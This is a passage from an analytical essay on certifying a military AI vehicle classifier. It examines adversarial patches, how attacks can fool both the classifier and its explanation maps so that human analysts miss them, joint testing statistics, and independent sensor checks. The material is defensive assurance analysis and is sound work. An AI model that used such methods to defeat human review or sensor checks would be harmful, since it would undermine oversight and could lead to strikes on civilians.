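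The budget in the second claim is an area on the ground because a share of the image would be misleading. In an image that covers 50 by 50 metres, a patch covering 2% of the image, a common size in research, would cover 50 square metres, about five times the area of a car. It could hide the car completely, and then no classifier could recognise it. A patch of 3 square metres, the budget in the claim, covers about a third of the car. Certificates help only if they cover patches of that size, and even then they don't apply to a tarpaulin over the whole vehicle.

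The third claim has a gap even if nobody attacks the map. If a patch hides a vehicle, the classifier raises no flag, so the analyst has no map to check. Explanations can help only against false alarms, such as when the classifier labels a pattern on empty ground as a truck. For hidden vehicles, the assurance case needs another safeguard, such as having analysts search a random sample of unflagged images.

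### Why two safeguards may be worth only one

Consider 1,000 attempts to create a false flag. The classifier resists 900 of them, and the other 100 produce a flag and a map for the analyst to check. If the analyst's chance of missing an attack is 10% whatever happened at the first stage, 10 of the 100 get through. The two safeguards together then miss 1% of all attacks:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{classifier misses}) \times P(\text{analyst misses} \mid \text{classifier misses}) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

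The second factor may be much higher than the assurance case assumes, because the map comes from the same classifier and altered image as the flag. Attacks like the one by Zhang and colleagues are designed to change the classifier's answer while keeping the map plausible. If all 100 attacks that fool the classifier come with convincing maps, the analyst may miss every one, which would make the second factor 1 and the total 10%, ten times the figure in the assurance case. If half of them mislead the analyst, the total is 5%.

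Separate tests cannot distinguish these cases, because in each one the classifier misses 10% of the attacks and the analyst, tested separately, could miss 10% of all the altered images. These two figures show only that the share missed by both is between 0 and 10%. An approver who has only those figures should assume 10%, which gives no credit for the second safeguard.

Even the 10% figure applies only to the mix of attacks in the test. An enemy who finds out which patterns work will use only those. If the same 100 patterns got past both safeguards, nearly every attempt could then succeed.

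It is better to test both safeguards together, by having analysts review the output of attacks designed to defeat the classifier and the explanation map at once. If none of 300 independent attacks got past both, the supplier could say with 95% confidence that the true success rate of similar attacks was below about 1%. If even one succeeded, the supplier would need a larger trial to support the same claim.

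The difference matters for the fourth claim. With 50 attempts a year, a 1% rate means one undetected false flag every two years, while a 10% rate means five a year. Whether either is acceptable depends on the consequences. A false flag might only waste an hour of a drone's time, but it could also contribute to an attack on a civilian lorry and kill people. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about civilian systems and proposes criteria for adjusting measures such as human oversight and technical robustness to the level of risk.

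The UK ministry also allows a supplier to argue that the AI adds no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. For the vehicle classifier, the comparison would have to include attacks. A printed pattern that a network classifies as a truck may look like a printed pattern to an analyst working alone, so the classifier could improve the analyst's results on ordinary images but worsen them when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

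### Explanations, test results or independent checks

People who want approval to require explanations are mainly concerned with responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The AI Act's article on oversight also depends on people who can interpret an output well enough to reject it. An explanation can also expose a model that is right for the wrong reason. A classifier trained in the desert might recognise vehicles by their tracks in the sand and then miss a truck on tarmac. High accuracy on desert images would not reveal this, but a saliency map that highlighted the tracks might.

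The objection is that a supplier can meet such a requirement with maps that don't serve this purpose. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations of a biased model did not significantly protect clinicians, and a dishonest supplier can train a network to produce acceptable maps. The Red Cross's concern also goes beyond maps. Commanders could predict what a weapon will do from thorough testing and limits on its use, even if nobody could explain its individual classifications.

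The UK ministry comes closest to the second view, that tested performance matters more than explanation. The White House memorandum is similar, since it requires rigorous testing and omits explainability. The best argument for this view is that a test can measure the result that matters, which is whether analysts make fewer serious errors with the classifier than without it, including under attack. If they do, the approver doesn't have to settle whether the maps are faithful, because the results already include any benefit from the maps.

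But a test covers only the conditions and attacks its designers anticipated, and an enemy can choose a new attack after the system enters service. Anders and colleagues proved that two networks can give the same answers on every realistic test image and still behave differently on others. The ministry itself warns against expecting AI to be reliable outside the conditions it was designed for, and wartime conditions may change within weeks.

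A third approach is to assume that the classifier will sometimes be fooled and restrict its use to settings with independent sensors and checks. The UK policy also includes much of this approach. Teams must limit a system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. They should identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator, and an expert should check outputs that support important or risky decisions. The argument for this approach is that it relies less on the classifier or its explanations. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not change what a radar measures, so the camera and radar are less likely to fail together than a flag and its own map. In simulated driving tests by Wong and colleagues, a simple comparison with the navigation route blocked an attack that had fooled the neural network.

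The assumption that the sensors are independent still has to be tested, because a good decoy can match a vehicle's shape, heat and radar reflection and fool all of them. Extra checks also take time and equipment, and a second sensor may not pass over the same place until the vehicle has gone. The Trump administration objects to restrictions more broadly. In its memorandum, it blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier governments for slowing AI adoption while competitors continued to deploy it, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers.

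For the vehicle classifier, the second and third approaches work better together, because independent checks can catch attacks that the tests left out, and the tests can show whether the checks are independent. Explanation maps can help developers find faults such as the classifier's reliance on tracks, the kind of task for which Müller's review found them most consistently useful. The assurance case should not count the maps as a safeguard against attack until a joint trial has shown that analysts using them catch errors.
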